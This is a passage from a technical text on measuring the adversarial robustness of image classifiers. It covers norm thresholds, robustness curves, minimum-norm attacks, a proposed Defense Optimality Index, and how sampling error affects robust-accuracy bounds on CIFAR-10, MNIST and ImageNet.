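| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127 steps | 2.3 steps |
| ℓ1, 12 | 255 steps, for 12 values at once | 1 step |

An ℓ∞ perturbation therefore tends to look like faint grain over the whole picture, while an ℓ1 perturbation can be a few bright dots. The ℓ0 norm limits only how many values change, so each changed value can go from black to full brightness.

The right norm also depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that ℓ0 may suit inputs made of binary features better than ℓ∞. If every feature must be 0 or 1, an attacker can change nothing under an ℓ∞ threshold below 1 and can flip every feature at a threshold of 1.

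### How the allowed sets overlap

Two inequalities connect ℓ∞ and ℓ2:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

The left inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change, so the sum is at least as big. The right inequality holds because the sum has d terms, none larger than the square of the largest change.

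Call the set of all perturbations up to a given size a ball, and that size its radius. The inequalities mean that the ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. A larger set gives the attacker more options, so the true robust accuracies line up in the opposite order:

$$\text{RA}_2(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}) \;\le\; \text{RA}_\infty(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \text{RA}_2(\varepsilon)$$

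For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the outer ℓ2 ball has a radius of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Robustness to every ℓ2 perturbation up to 1.74 would guarantee robustness under the usual ℓ∞ test. Passing the ℓ∞ test, however, guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.031, which is too small to be interesting.

The usual ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 falls between 0.031 and 1.74, so neither standard test implies the other. Raising every value by 8 steps is within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Raising a single value by 127 steps gives an ℓ2 size of 0.498, which is within the ℓ2 limit but almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. An attacker who must satisfy both limits can change at most 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8 steps.

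An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255 contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.016 and fits inside one of radius 6.09. The customary ℓ2 threshold of 3.0 again lies between these two radii.

The overlap also lets some bounds carry over from one norm to another. Every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of at most about 0.43, so robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 is also an upper bound on robust accuracy at an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5. This bound is usually loose, because the ℓ∞ attack can't make large changes to a few pixels.

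### Robust accuracy cannot rise with the threshold

Within one norm, true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the threshold grows. Take two thresholds ε₁ < ε₂. Any perturbation of size at most ε₁ also has size at most ε₂. An image that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε₂ is therefore also robust up to ε₁, and

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon_2)\;\le\;\text{RA}(\varepsilon_1)$$

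Reported robust accuracy can rise as the threshold grows, even though true robust accuracy can't. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD on 1,000 images at 4/255, then again from scratch at 8/255, and 540 images survive at the smaller threshold but 555 at the larger. At least 15 images must have broken at 4/255 and survived at 8/255, even though the adversarial examples found for them at 4/255 are also allowed at 8/255.

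This can happen because a larger threshold changes PGD's entire path, rather than making it search the smaller set first and then the rest. Its step size is usually a fraction of ε, and its random start comes from the whole allowed set. For example, there might be a small pocket of misclassified images about 3/255 from the original. At a threshold of 4/255, the projection keeps the search close to that pocket. At 8/255, the attack takes bigger steps, jumps over the pocket and reaches a local maximum of the loss where the label is still correct.

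Carlini and colleagues say that if an attack's success rate ever drops as the threshold grows, the attack is probably flawed. If robust accuracy rises by one or two images, the cause could be an unlucky random start, but a rise of several percentage points means the attack is missing many adversarial examples that provably exist, and probably others that nobody knows about.

The arithmetic is easy to repair by counting any image broken at one threshold as broken at every larger one. In the example, this lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 to at most 54.0%. Croce and Hein point out that it also saves time, since PGD needn't attack those images again. But the repair doesn't improve the search, and it hides the evidence that the search was weak.

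Large thresholds also limit how high the curve can stay. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy can't exceed 10% at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image solid grey and the test set has equally many images of all ten classes. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a claim of median robustness above 9 isn't credible. They advise continuing the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

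Measured robust accuracy can fall steadily as the threshold grows and still be far too high. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtered transformations of the input, includes a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Under PGD, robust accuracy fell from 76.13% at an ℓ∞ threshold of 2/255 to 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255, a loss of less than 18 points for a tenfold increase in the threshold. The paper describes these figures as an upper bound that can overestimate security, and separately reports attacks designed for the defence. A drop this small is a reason to suspect that the attack is too weak, since accuracy has to collapse somewhere before 127.5/255.

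### One run per threshold, or one distance per image

PGD and AutoAttack are fixed-threshold attacks, which need a separate run for each point on the curve. FAB, Carlini-Wagner and the linear-region attack are minimum-norm attacks, which cover every threshold in one run. For an image x with label y, such an attack tries to find

$$d^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\delta\rVert_p : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

where x + δ must also be a valid image. An image is robust at threshold ε exactly when d*(x) is larger than ε.

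Finding d* exactly is as hard as the verification problems described at the start. The attack returns the size d(x) of the smallest successful perturbation it happened to find. Since that perturbation really does cause an error, the smallest one can't be any larger:

$$d(x)\;\ge\; d^*(x)$$

So each distance d(x) found by the attack is an upper bound on the true distance d*(x) for that image. If an image is robust at threshold ε, then d*(x) > ε, so d(x) > ε and the image is counted in the attack's curve. Images that are not robust may also be counted, so the attack's curve lies on or above the true curve at every threshold.

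Suppose an attack on five images returns distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 for four of them and finds no adversarial perturbation for the fifth. The distance of 0 belongs to an image that the model already misclassifies, and the fifth image's distance counts as infinite. Robust accuracy is 80% at a threshold of 0.2, 60% at 0.5 and 40% at 1.0. If a second attack finds a perturbation of size 0.4 for the image at 0.6, the evaluator keeps the smaller distance. Robust accuracy at 0.5 drops to 40%, and the other two figures stay the same.

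A curve made from distances can never rise, however bad the attack is, because raising ε cannot increase the number of distances above it. The evaluator therefore loses a useful check that repeated PGD runs provide, since a rise in their curve shows that the attack missed adversarial examples.

Which method is faster depends on how many thresholds the evaluator wants. Croce and Hein timed both on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 restarts each. PGD took 31,900 seconds for five thresholds, or about 6,400 seconds per threshold, while FAB took 12,093 seconds for all thresholds together. PGD would therefore have been faster for one threshold but slightly slower for two. Carlini and colleagues mention a compromise, which is to run a fixed-threshold attack inside a binary search. If the attack succeeds on an image at 8/255, the evaluator tries 4/255, and if it fails there, the evaluator tries 6/255.

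### When the curves of two models cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting robustness as a curve over all thresholds, so that the analysis does not depend on the choice of a single one. The full curve is useful because models can rank differently at different thresholds. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the ranking can change within the range of thresholds that researchers commonly use.

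The paper reports error rates under PGD for small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table converts these to robust accuracy under ℓ∞. "Margin training" adds a term that pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
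| Margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. These figures are upper bounds from one attack, so the true curves may cross elsewhere, and the one-point gap at the bottom of the last column is too small to mean much. The drop from first place to 19 points behind the leader is harder to attribute to the attack's limitations.

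In principle, the order of two classifiers can change any number of times as the threshold grows. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two sets of thresholds with none in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the threshold grows, but the two classifiers' accuracies can drop at different thresholds. If model A scores 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% at four increasing thresholds and model B scores 80%, 80%, 60% and 60%, the lead changes at each step.

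Schott and colleagues compared the adversarially trained MNIST network from the previous section with their own classifier, Binary ABS. Binary ABS rounds each pixel to black or white, then chooses the digit whose learned model of handwriting best explains the image. At the customary ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3, robust accuracy was 88% for the adversarially trained network and 77% for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues called the network's lead an artefact of the threshold, because it had been trained for exactly 0.3, and said a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

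Their median distances support this. The median, the threshold at which accuracy falls to 50%, was 0.34 for the adversarially trained network and 0.44 for Binary ABS. The adversarially trained network's accuracy therefore fell by about 38 percentage points between 0.30 and 0.34. "Artefact" is perhaps too strong, since the network did do better at 0.3 under the attacks they tried. But someone interested in small perturbations in general has no reason to treat 0.30 and 0.34 so differently.

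Risse and colleagues found traces of the same effect in networks trained with margin terms on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The curves bend at about 0.1, the threshold used in training. The researchers suggest that training may move the boundaries until they are just over the threshold distance from the images, which improves the reported number but little else. Evaluating at several thresholds makes the bend visible but doesn't prevent the effect.

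Reporting more than one threshold was not standard practice in 2019 and 2020. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in those years and found that 12 gave results for a single threshold, five for a few, and five for the full range. They also searched the literature for reasons behind the customary thresholds but found none.

### Why a lead under one norm may vanish under another

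Linear classifiers show the cause most simply. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w · x + b, where w is a list of weights. The distance from an image to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\ \text{ under } \ell_2,\qquad \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_1}\ \text{ under } \ell_\infty$$

if we ignore the limits on pixel values. Switching norms divides all of a classifier's distances by a different constant, which stretches or squeezes its curve horizontally but leaves the shape alone. The constant depends on the weights, though, so two classifiers stretch by different amounts.

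If two linear classifiers have weights (5, 0) and (3, 4) and both give an image a score of 1, the image is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from each decision boundary, because both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 5. The ℓ∞ distances are 0.2 and 0.14, because the absolute weights add up to 5 and 7. The classifiers are therefore equally robust on this image under ℓ2, but the first, which relies on a single value, is more robust under ℓ∞. Curves that cross under one norm may therefore not cross under another, as Risse and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. For neural networks, even the shape of the curve can change with the norm.

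Trained networks can differ greatly in how their accuracy under attack depends on the norm. Schott and colleagues attacked the same MNIST models under ℓ∞ at 0.3, ℓ2 at 1.5 and ℓ0 at 12 pixels. The version of their classifier without rounding had 80% accuracy under ℓ2 and 78% under ℓ0, but only 8% under ℓ∞. The adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy under ℓ∞ but 0% under ℓ0, compared with 19% under ℓ0 for an undefended network.

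Scionis and colleagues have the most extensive recent data, with 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. They used a fixed set of 1,000 images for each dataset, so differences between models don't come from the choice of images. These are AutoAttack's results for five of the CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
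| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

C6 leads C11 by 22 points under ℓ∞ and trails it by 34 points under ℓ1. Training against three norms at once gave C9 fairly even results, but C11 is at least as good in every column. The five models also differ in architecture and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm.

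Three of the ImageNet models rank in the top four under every norm that Scionis and colleagues tested, including ℓ0. All three come from the same paper and were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Rankings that move with the threshold

Scionis and colleagues also built their own attack, which combines several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest distance found for each image. They used 17 of the models to decide how to divide the computation among the attacks and kept the other 13 for testing. They measured computation in queries, which are forward or backward passes through the network. The largest version uses up to 12,000 queries per image and returns the whole curve, while AutoAttack used as many as 7,566 on one model at a single threshold.

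At the usual thresholds, this combination gave a robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack's on all 13 test models under ℓ2, and 1.5 points lower on average. The largest difference was on I3, an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack gave 20.3% and the combination gave 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. An evaluator who needs only the usual ℓ∞ figure therefore gains nothing from switching, but AutoAttack's ℓ2 bounds appear to be looser than its ℓ∞ bounds.

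Comparing whole curves shows that a model with a clear lead at one threshold can fall behind at larger ones. At an ℓ2 threshold of 0.5, AutoAttack gives 71.1% for model C19 and 58.9% for C9, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger thresholds. At an ℓ∞ threshold of 4/255, ImageNet model I3 leads I1 by 53.9% to 45.2%, but I1 leads at larger thresholds.

To see how often this happens, Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by AutoAttack at ten thresholds. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. These counts make the customary ranking look worse than it is, because the range includes extremes. As the threshold approaches zero, models are ranked by clean accuracy, and at very large thresholds nearly every model is close to 0% and the order depends on a few images. A move of five places also means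 little if the models are half a point apart. C19's loss of its 12-point lead over C9 is better evidence of the problem than these counts.

### An index that needs no threshold

As a remedy, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which summarises a model's whole curve in one number. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define an imaginary best model, the "defence frontier". The index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve:

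$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_{\text{frontier}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

Here ρ(ε) is the reported robust accuracy at threshold ε, and ε_max is the threshold at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. A model that matched the frontier on every image would score 100%.

The area under each curve is the mean distance over all images, because an image with distance d counts as robust at every threshold below d and so adds exactly d to the area before averaging. The index is therefore a model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. Carlini and colleagues had already listed the mean smallest perturbation as an alternative definition of robustness.

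Like any mean, the index can hide what happens at a particular threshold. Suppose model A has distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 on three images, and model B has 0.5 on each. The frontier's distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2. The index is higher for A (82%) than for B (68%) because A is very robust on one image, but at a threshold of 0.45, A gets only one of the three images right and B gets all three.

Something similar happens with the real models. C6 has the highest index under ℓ∞, at 87.7%, ahead of C4 at 83.8%. But at the usual threshold of 8/255, the same attack gives C4 67.9% and C6 66.7%. Since C6 has the larger area, it must be more robust than C4 at some other thresholds. Whether C6 is the better model depends on whether those thresholds matter.

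The index replaces the choice of a threshold with other choices. It gives equal weight to equal intervals of ε up to ε_max, which may include thresholds so large that the perturbation changes what the image shows. It also requires choosing a norm, which affects the ranking. C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. The pool of models affects the percentages, so adding a better model would lower the other models' scores, but it doesn't affect their order because all the models share the same denominator.

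The index also depends on the strength of the attack. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, but it can raise or lower the index, because the index is a ratio and the attack reduces the frontier's distances as well as the model's. Under ℓ0, raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised C9's index from 60.8% to 64.6% and lowered that of another model, C15, from 60.3% to 56.8%. The index is therefore not an upper bound, although the distances used to compute it are. The ranking of the models was still the same at all three budgets for six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

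Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that every attack in their pool uses gradients, so the index may flatter a model that masks its gradients.

### Small differences in the stated threshold

Two evaluations described as using "the standard threshold" may use different ones. The ℓ2 threshold of 0.5 is for colour values between 0 and 1, and it becomes 127.5 on the 0–255 scale. For ℓ0, some evaluations count changed pixels and others count changed colour values, and changing one pixel can change three values. Sparse-AutoAttack, an ℓ0 counterpart of AutoAttack, counts whole pixels.

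The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation depends on image size. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, so a perturbation that looks the same has twice the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 threshold of 3.0 is therefore stricter for large images than for small ones, while an ℓ∞ threshold of 4/255 allows the same change per value at any size.

The most common discrepancy is between 8/255 and 0.031. RobustBench's April 2026 list for CIFAR-10 marked seven models as using 0.031 but ranked them with the rest. The smaller threshold can only raise a model's true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and any gain is probably small. In the results of Risse and colleagues, the adversarially trained network lost 24 points between 4/255 and 8/255, or six points per step of 1/255. At that rate, the difference of 0.095 of a step would raise accuracy by about 0.6 points.

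The small difference between thresholds of 0.031 and 8/255 (about 0.0314) can still be enough to change the order of models with similar bounds. The model in 63rd place had a bound of 53.57% at 0.031, and the models in 64th and 65th place had bounds of 53.51% and 53.42% at 8/255.

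## Computing the bound on part of the test set

Strong attacks take so long that many researchers run them on only part of the test set. Croce and colleagues timed several attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using one graphics processor. PGD with 10,000 random starts took about 18 hours per threshold, or about 90 hours for the five thresholds in their results. Their linear-region attack took 150 hours for all thresholds. At these speeds, the full test set of 10,000 images would take 15 days per threshold with PGD and about four months for all thresholds with the linear-region attack. DeepFool finished the 500 images in under a minute but was the weakest attack.

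The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of images, starting points and rounds. Croce and Hein count each round of FAB as two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. With 100 rounds from each of 100 starting points, FAB needs about 30,000 passes per image, or 300 million for 10,000 images. When Croce and colleagues moved on to CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million units, they cut PGD from 10,000 starting points to 1,000 and the sample from 500 images to 100.

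Testing fewer images makes a strong attack practical to run, but it adds sampling error, which can make the reported robust accuracy too low as well as too high.

### What the bound covers

A robust accuracy measured on 500 images could refer to those 500 images, to the full test set they came from, or to the population that the test set represents, such as all photographs collected and labelled in the same way. The counting argument for the upper bound applies to each image separately, so the bound is certain only for the images that the evaluator attacked.

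Let S be the attacked images and T the full test set. Write RA_S and RA_T for the true robust accuracy on each, and s̄_S for the share of S that survives the attack. The error in using s̄_S as an estimate of RA_T has two parts:

$$\bar s_S-\text{RA}_T \;=\; (\bar s_S-\text{RA}_S)\;+\;(\text{RA}_S-\text{RA}_T)$$

The first bracket is the attack error, which is never negative. The second is the sampling error, which can have either sign.

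Suppose half of 10,000 test images are robust, and a random sample of 500 contains 235 robust images instead of the expected 250. The attack breaks all but five of the 265 non-robust images, so 240 images survive. The reported robust accuracy is 48%, which is an upper bound on the sample's true robust accuracy (47%) but is below the true robust accuracy on the full test set (50%).

An evaluator who wants a bound that is guaranteed to hold for the full test set has to count every untested image as robust. In the example, the attack left 260 of the 500 images misclassified, so at most 9,740 of the 10,000 can be robust. The resulting bound of 97.4% is correct but almost useless, and any tighter bound has to rely on probability.

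### How large the sampling error is

If the evaluator draws n images at random from a large population, and a share p of that population would survive the attack, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share and p. For samples of reasonable size, the measured share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time, so 1.96 × SE is the usual 95% margin. Because p is unknown, the evaluator uses the measured share instead. The formula works for any yes-or-no outcome on randomly chosen inputs, including whether an attack on a language model succeeds on each prompt in a small set.

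A sample drawn without replacement from a finite test set tells us slightly more about that set than the formula suggests, because it leaves fewer images unknown. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where N is the size of the full test set. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points.

| Images attacked | Margin for the population, p = 50% | Margin for a test set of 10,000, p = 50% | Margin for the population, p = 10% or 90% |
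|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.3 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.0 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 0 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The correction for sampling from a finite test set hardly matters until the sample is a sizeable part of that set. Attacking all 10,000 images removes the sampling error for the test set, but a prediction of performance on new images still has a margin of about one percentage point.

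### Only the upper limit carries over

On the first 500 MNIST test images, 129 survived the linear-region attack at an ℓ2 threshold of 1.5, which gives the robust accuracy of 25.8% reported earlier. The usual two-sided interval, from 22.0% to 29.6%, estimates the share of images in the population that would survive this attack. The true robust accuracy could be far below 22.0%, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples. FAB later lowered the figure for the same images to 12.2%.

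A one-sided upper limit makes a claim that the evidence can support. It uses 1.645 standard errors, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side:

$$0.258 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.258\times 0.742}{500}} \approx 0.290$$

If the 500 images were a random sample, then with 95% confidence, at most about 29% of the population would survive the attack. True robust accuracy can't exceed the survival rate, so the same limit applies to it. The same calculation on the FAB result gives a limit of 14.6%.

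The simple formula is unreliable when very few images survive or very few break. At a threshold of 2.5, two of the 500 images survived the linear-region attack, and the two-sided formula gives an interval from −0.15% to 0.95%. At 3.0 none survived, and the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a sample of 500 images cannot prove that no robust image exists.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With p̂ for the measured share and z = 1.96, it is

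$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For two survivors out of 500, this interval runs from 0.11% to 1.45%. It is reasonable to use it whenever fewer than about ten images survive or fewer than about ten break, and it does no harm in other cases.

An exact interval, computed directly from the binomial probabilities, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually a little wider than an approximate one. The calculation is easy when no image in the sample survives the attack. If a share p of the population would survive, the chance of seeing no survivors among 500 random images is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at p = 0.6%, so 0.6% is the one-sided 95% upper limit.

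### Choosing the images

All of these margins assume a random sample. Many evaluators take the first n images, as Croce and colleagues did. This is easy to reproduce and lets researchers test the same images across papers, but the first n images resemble a random sample only if the order of the images in the test set is unrelated to their difficulty.

The order of the test images matters in MNIST. Its creators describe the first 5,000 as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which came from a different group of writers. The 29% limit above therefore strictly applies only to digits like those in the first half. If the second half is also easier to attack, the limit for the full test set is lower, but the first 500 images are not enough to tell.

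The problem is worse on ImageNet, whose validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The images are often stored in one folder per class, so the first 1,000 in folder order cover only 20 classes, all of them fish or birds. A random sample of 1,000 would still miss about 36% of the classes. Drawing the same number of images from every class covers them all, and it also reduces the sampling error if some classes are easier to attack than others.

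Some evaluators attack only images that the model classifies correctly. They then have to multiply the share of those images still classified correctly under attack by the model's clean accuracy, which should be measured on the full test set.

Using the same subset for years makes results comparable, but people gradually adapt to it. An attack tuned on 1,000 images may do worse on the others, so its bound may be too low for the full test set. Defenders can also unintentionally favour a subset by choosing the model that scores best on it. If a team trains ten equally robust models with a robust accuracy of 50%, tests each on 500 images, and publishes the best score, that score would be about 3.4 points too high on average if the sampling errors were independent. The error is smaller when the models are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same ones.

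In their RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues raise a related worry that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two or so public models per dataset that some attacks might have overfitted to those models. An evaluator can guard against overfitting to particular images by drawing a fresh random sample and publishing the list of images with the result.

### Clean accuracy as a check

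Measuring clean accuracy takes one forward pass per image, so an evaluator can nearly always do it on the full test set. Comparing the full-set figure with clean accuracy on the subset is a quick way to check whether the subset is typical. If a model gets 90% of the full test set right, its accuracy on 500 random images should be within about 2.6 points of that. A larger gap suggests that the subset is unusually easy or hard, or that the evaluator loaded the wrong model or processed the images differently.

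The comparison can also improve the estimate. Suppose the model gets 460 of the 500 images right when clean and 250 survive the attack, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The subset's clean accuracy is 92%, compared with 90% on the full test set, so the subset is slightly too easy. Since 250 of the 460 correctly classified images survived, a better estimate for the full test set is

$$0.90\times\frac{250}{460}\approx 48.9\%$$

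Statisticians call this post-stratification. It removes the error from having the wrong share of correctly classified images, but the 460 images may still be unusually easy or hard to attack. The margin therefore shrinks only from 4.4 to 4.1 points.

### More images or a stronger attack

With a fixed compute budget, the evaluator must choose between running a weak attack on many images and a strong one on few. The better choice depends on whether the weak attack or the small sample introduces more error. On the MNIST network, using 100 FAB starts instead of one lowered measured robust accuracy by about 35 points, while the sampling margin with 500 images was at most 4.4 points. Running the one-start attack on all 10,000 images would have reduced the sampling error but left the much larger overestimate caused by the weak attack.

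For many adversarially trained models, however, running a faster attack on every test image takes less time than running AutoAttack on a random tenth of them, and gives a result closer to that of a full AutoAttack run. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the probability margin attack (PMA), which increases the highest wrong-label probability minus the probability of the correct label. On ten leading CIFAR-10 models, PMA gave a robust accuracy at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, in about 3% of the time. AutoAttack on a random 1,000 of the 10,000 images would take about 10% of the time of a full run and have a sampling margin of about 2.7 points. It would be risky to assume the same for an unfamiliar defence that might mask its gradients.

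An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by running a fast attack on every image and a slow one on a random sample of the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 images are still classified correctly after the fast attack, and the slow attack then breaks 50 of a random 500 of them. The slow attack would break about 10% of the 6,000, so the estimated robust accuracy under both attacks is 54%. The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if the evaluator had run the slow attack on 500 images from the whole test set. Robust accuracy on all 10,000 images is also certain to be at most 59.5%, since the evaluator has an adversarial example or an ordinary error for 4,050 of them.

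### Sample sizes in published evaluations

Published sample sizes vary by a factor of more than 100. RobustBench uses all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but a fixed subset of 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Evaluation | Images attacked | How chosen | 95% margin at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep It Real*, 2025 | 64 | correctly classified | ±12.3 |
| Croce and colleagues, 2019, large networks | 100 | first in the test set | ±9.8 |
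| Croce and colleagues, 2019, main experiments | 500 | first in the test set | ±4.4 |
| DiffPure, original evaluation, 2022 | 512 | fixed random subset | ±4.3 |
| Scionis and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 | fixed subset | ±3.1 |
| Durgule, 2026 | 3,000 | correctly classified | ±1.8 |
| RobustBench, ImageNet | 5,000 | fixed subset | ±1.4 |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | full test set | ±1.0 |

The margin for each sample size assumes random sampling, so it leaves out any bias from how the evaluators chose the images.

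Samples tend to be smallest where each classification takes a lot of compute. Evaluations of diffusion purification, for example, often stop at about 500 images, and Du and colleagues used only 100 for ImageNet. With samples this small, even large differences from earlier work can be uncertain. In *Keep It Real*, nine of 64 images survived in the worst case, which gives a 95% Wilson interval from 7.6% to 24.6%.

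### A quarter of the test set and fewer rounds

The two kinds of error are hard to separate after the fact, as in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which proposes replacing the last layer of a robust network with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. To save computation, Wang attacked the same random 25% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images throughout (2,500 from each). Wang also cut the attacks from 100 rounds to 40 and left out FAB. The ImageNet tests used five validation images per class, 5,000 in all.

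Wang reports scores about 0.5% higher than on RobustBench and attributes the difference to borderline images that survived the shorter attack. That is plausible, but sampling error could produce a shift of the same size. With 2,500 of the 10,000 images, the margin of error at these robust accuracies is about 1.5 to 1.7 points, even after the finite-population correction. A similar shift across several models wouldn't rule out sampling error, because all the models were tested on the same 2,500 images and an easy sample would raise all their scores.

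Xie and colleagues tested four of the same unmodified models with standard AutoAttack, apparently on all 10,000 images, so we can compare the results.

| Unmodified model | Clean, 2,500 images | Clean, full test set | Robust, 2,500 images, shorter attack | Robust, full test set, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9% | 92.16% | 67.7% | 67.75% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.4% | 93.25% | 71.3% | 70.70% |
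| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.1% | 73.83% | 38.6% | 39.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6% | 75.23% | 42.7% | 42.68% |

Only one of the four robust accuracies is clearly higher in Wang's evaluation. Two are almost the same, and the smaller CIFAR-100 model scores 0.6 points lower, even though the attack was weaker. This lower score is more likely due to sampling than to the shorter attack, which might break a few images that a longer one misses but probably not enough to account for a difference equivalent to 15 of the 2,500 images.

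The clean accuracies, which no attack can affect, support the same conclusion. On the subset, they are slightly higher than on the full test set for CIFAR-10 and lower for CIFAR-100. The gap of 1.6 points for the larger CIFAR-100 model is just outside the expected margin of about 1.5. Wang's CIFAR-100 sample therefore seems to have been somewhat harder than average, which could have hidden the effect of the weaker attack.

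Running the standard 100-round AutoAttack on the same 2,500 images would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of sampling. Any difference from Wang's result would come from the attack, and any difference from the full-test-set score would come from sampling. Anyone who had saved the outcome for each image from an earlier full run could compute this result without running any new attacks.

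Wang argues that the discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, because every model was tested on the same images with the same settings. Using the same images removes much of the sampling error from a comparison, but some of the claimed gains are small. One CIFAR-100 model rises from 42.7% to 43.1%, a difference of ten images, and only a test on the paired results could show whether that is more than chance. The modified models also label each image partly according to the other images in its batch, so whether an image survives the attack can depend on how the evaluator grouped the images into batches.

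### A million images

Xie and colleagues instead built a test set of one million images, called CC1M. They started with about three million captioned images from the web and removed images without meaningful content and placeholders for missing pictures. They then measured how unusual each remaining image was and kept a million near the middle of the range.

These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues used the model's own prediction on the clean image as the correct answer. They measured "relative robustness", the share of images whose predicted label doesn't change under attack. This is more lenient than robust accuracy because it counts every robustly correct image, as well as images that the model gives the same wrong label before and after the attack.

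Xie and colleagues attacked five leading ImageNet models with 100 rounds of PMA. Relative robustness was above 59% on ImageNet and below 19% on CC1M, and the models' ranking also changed. They describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

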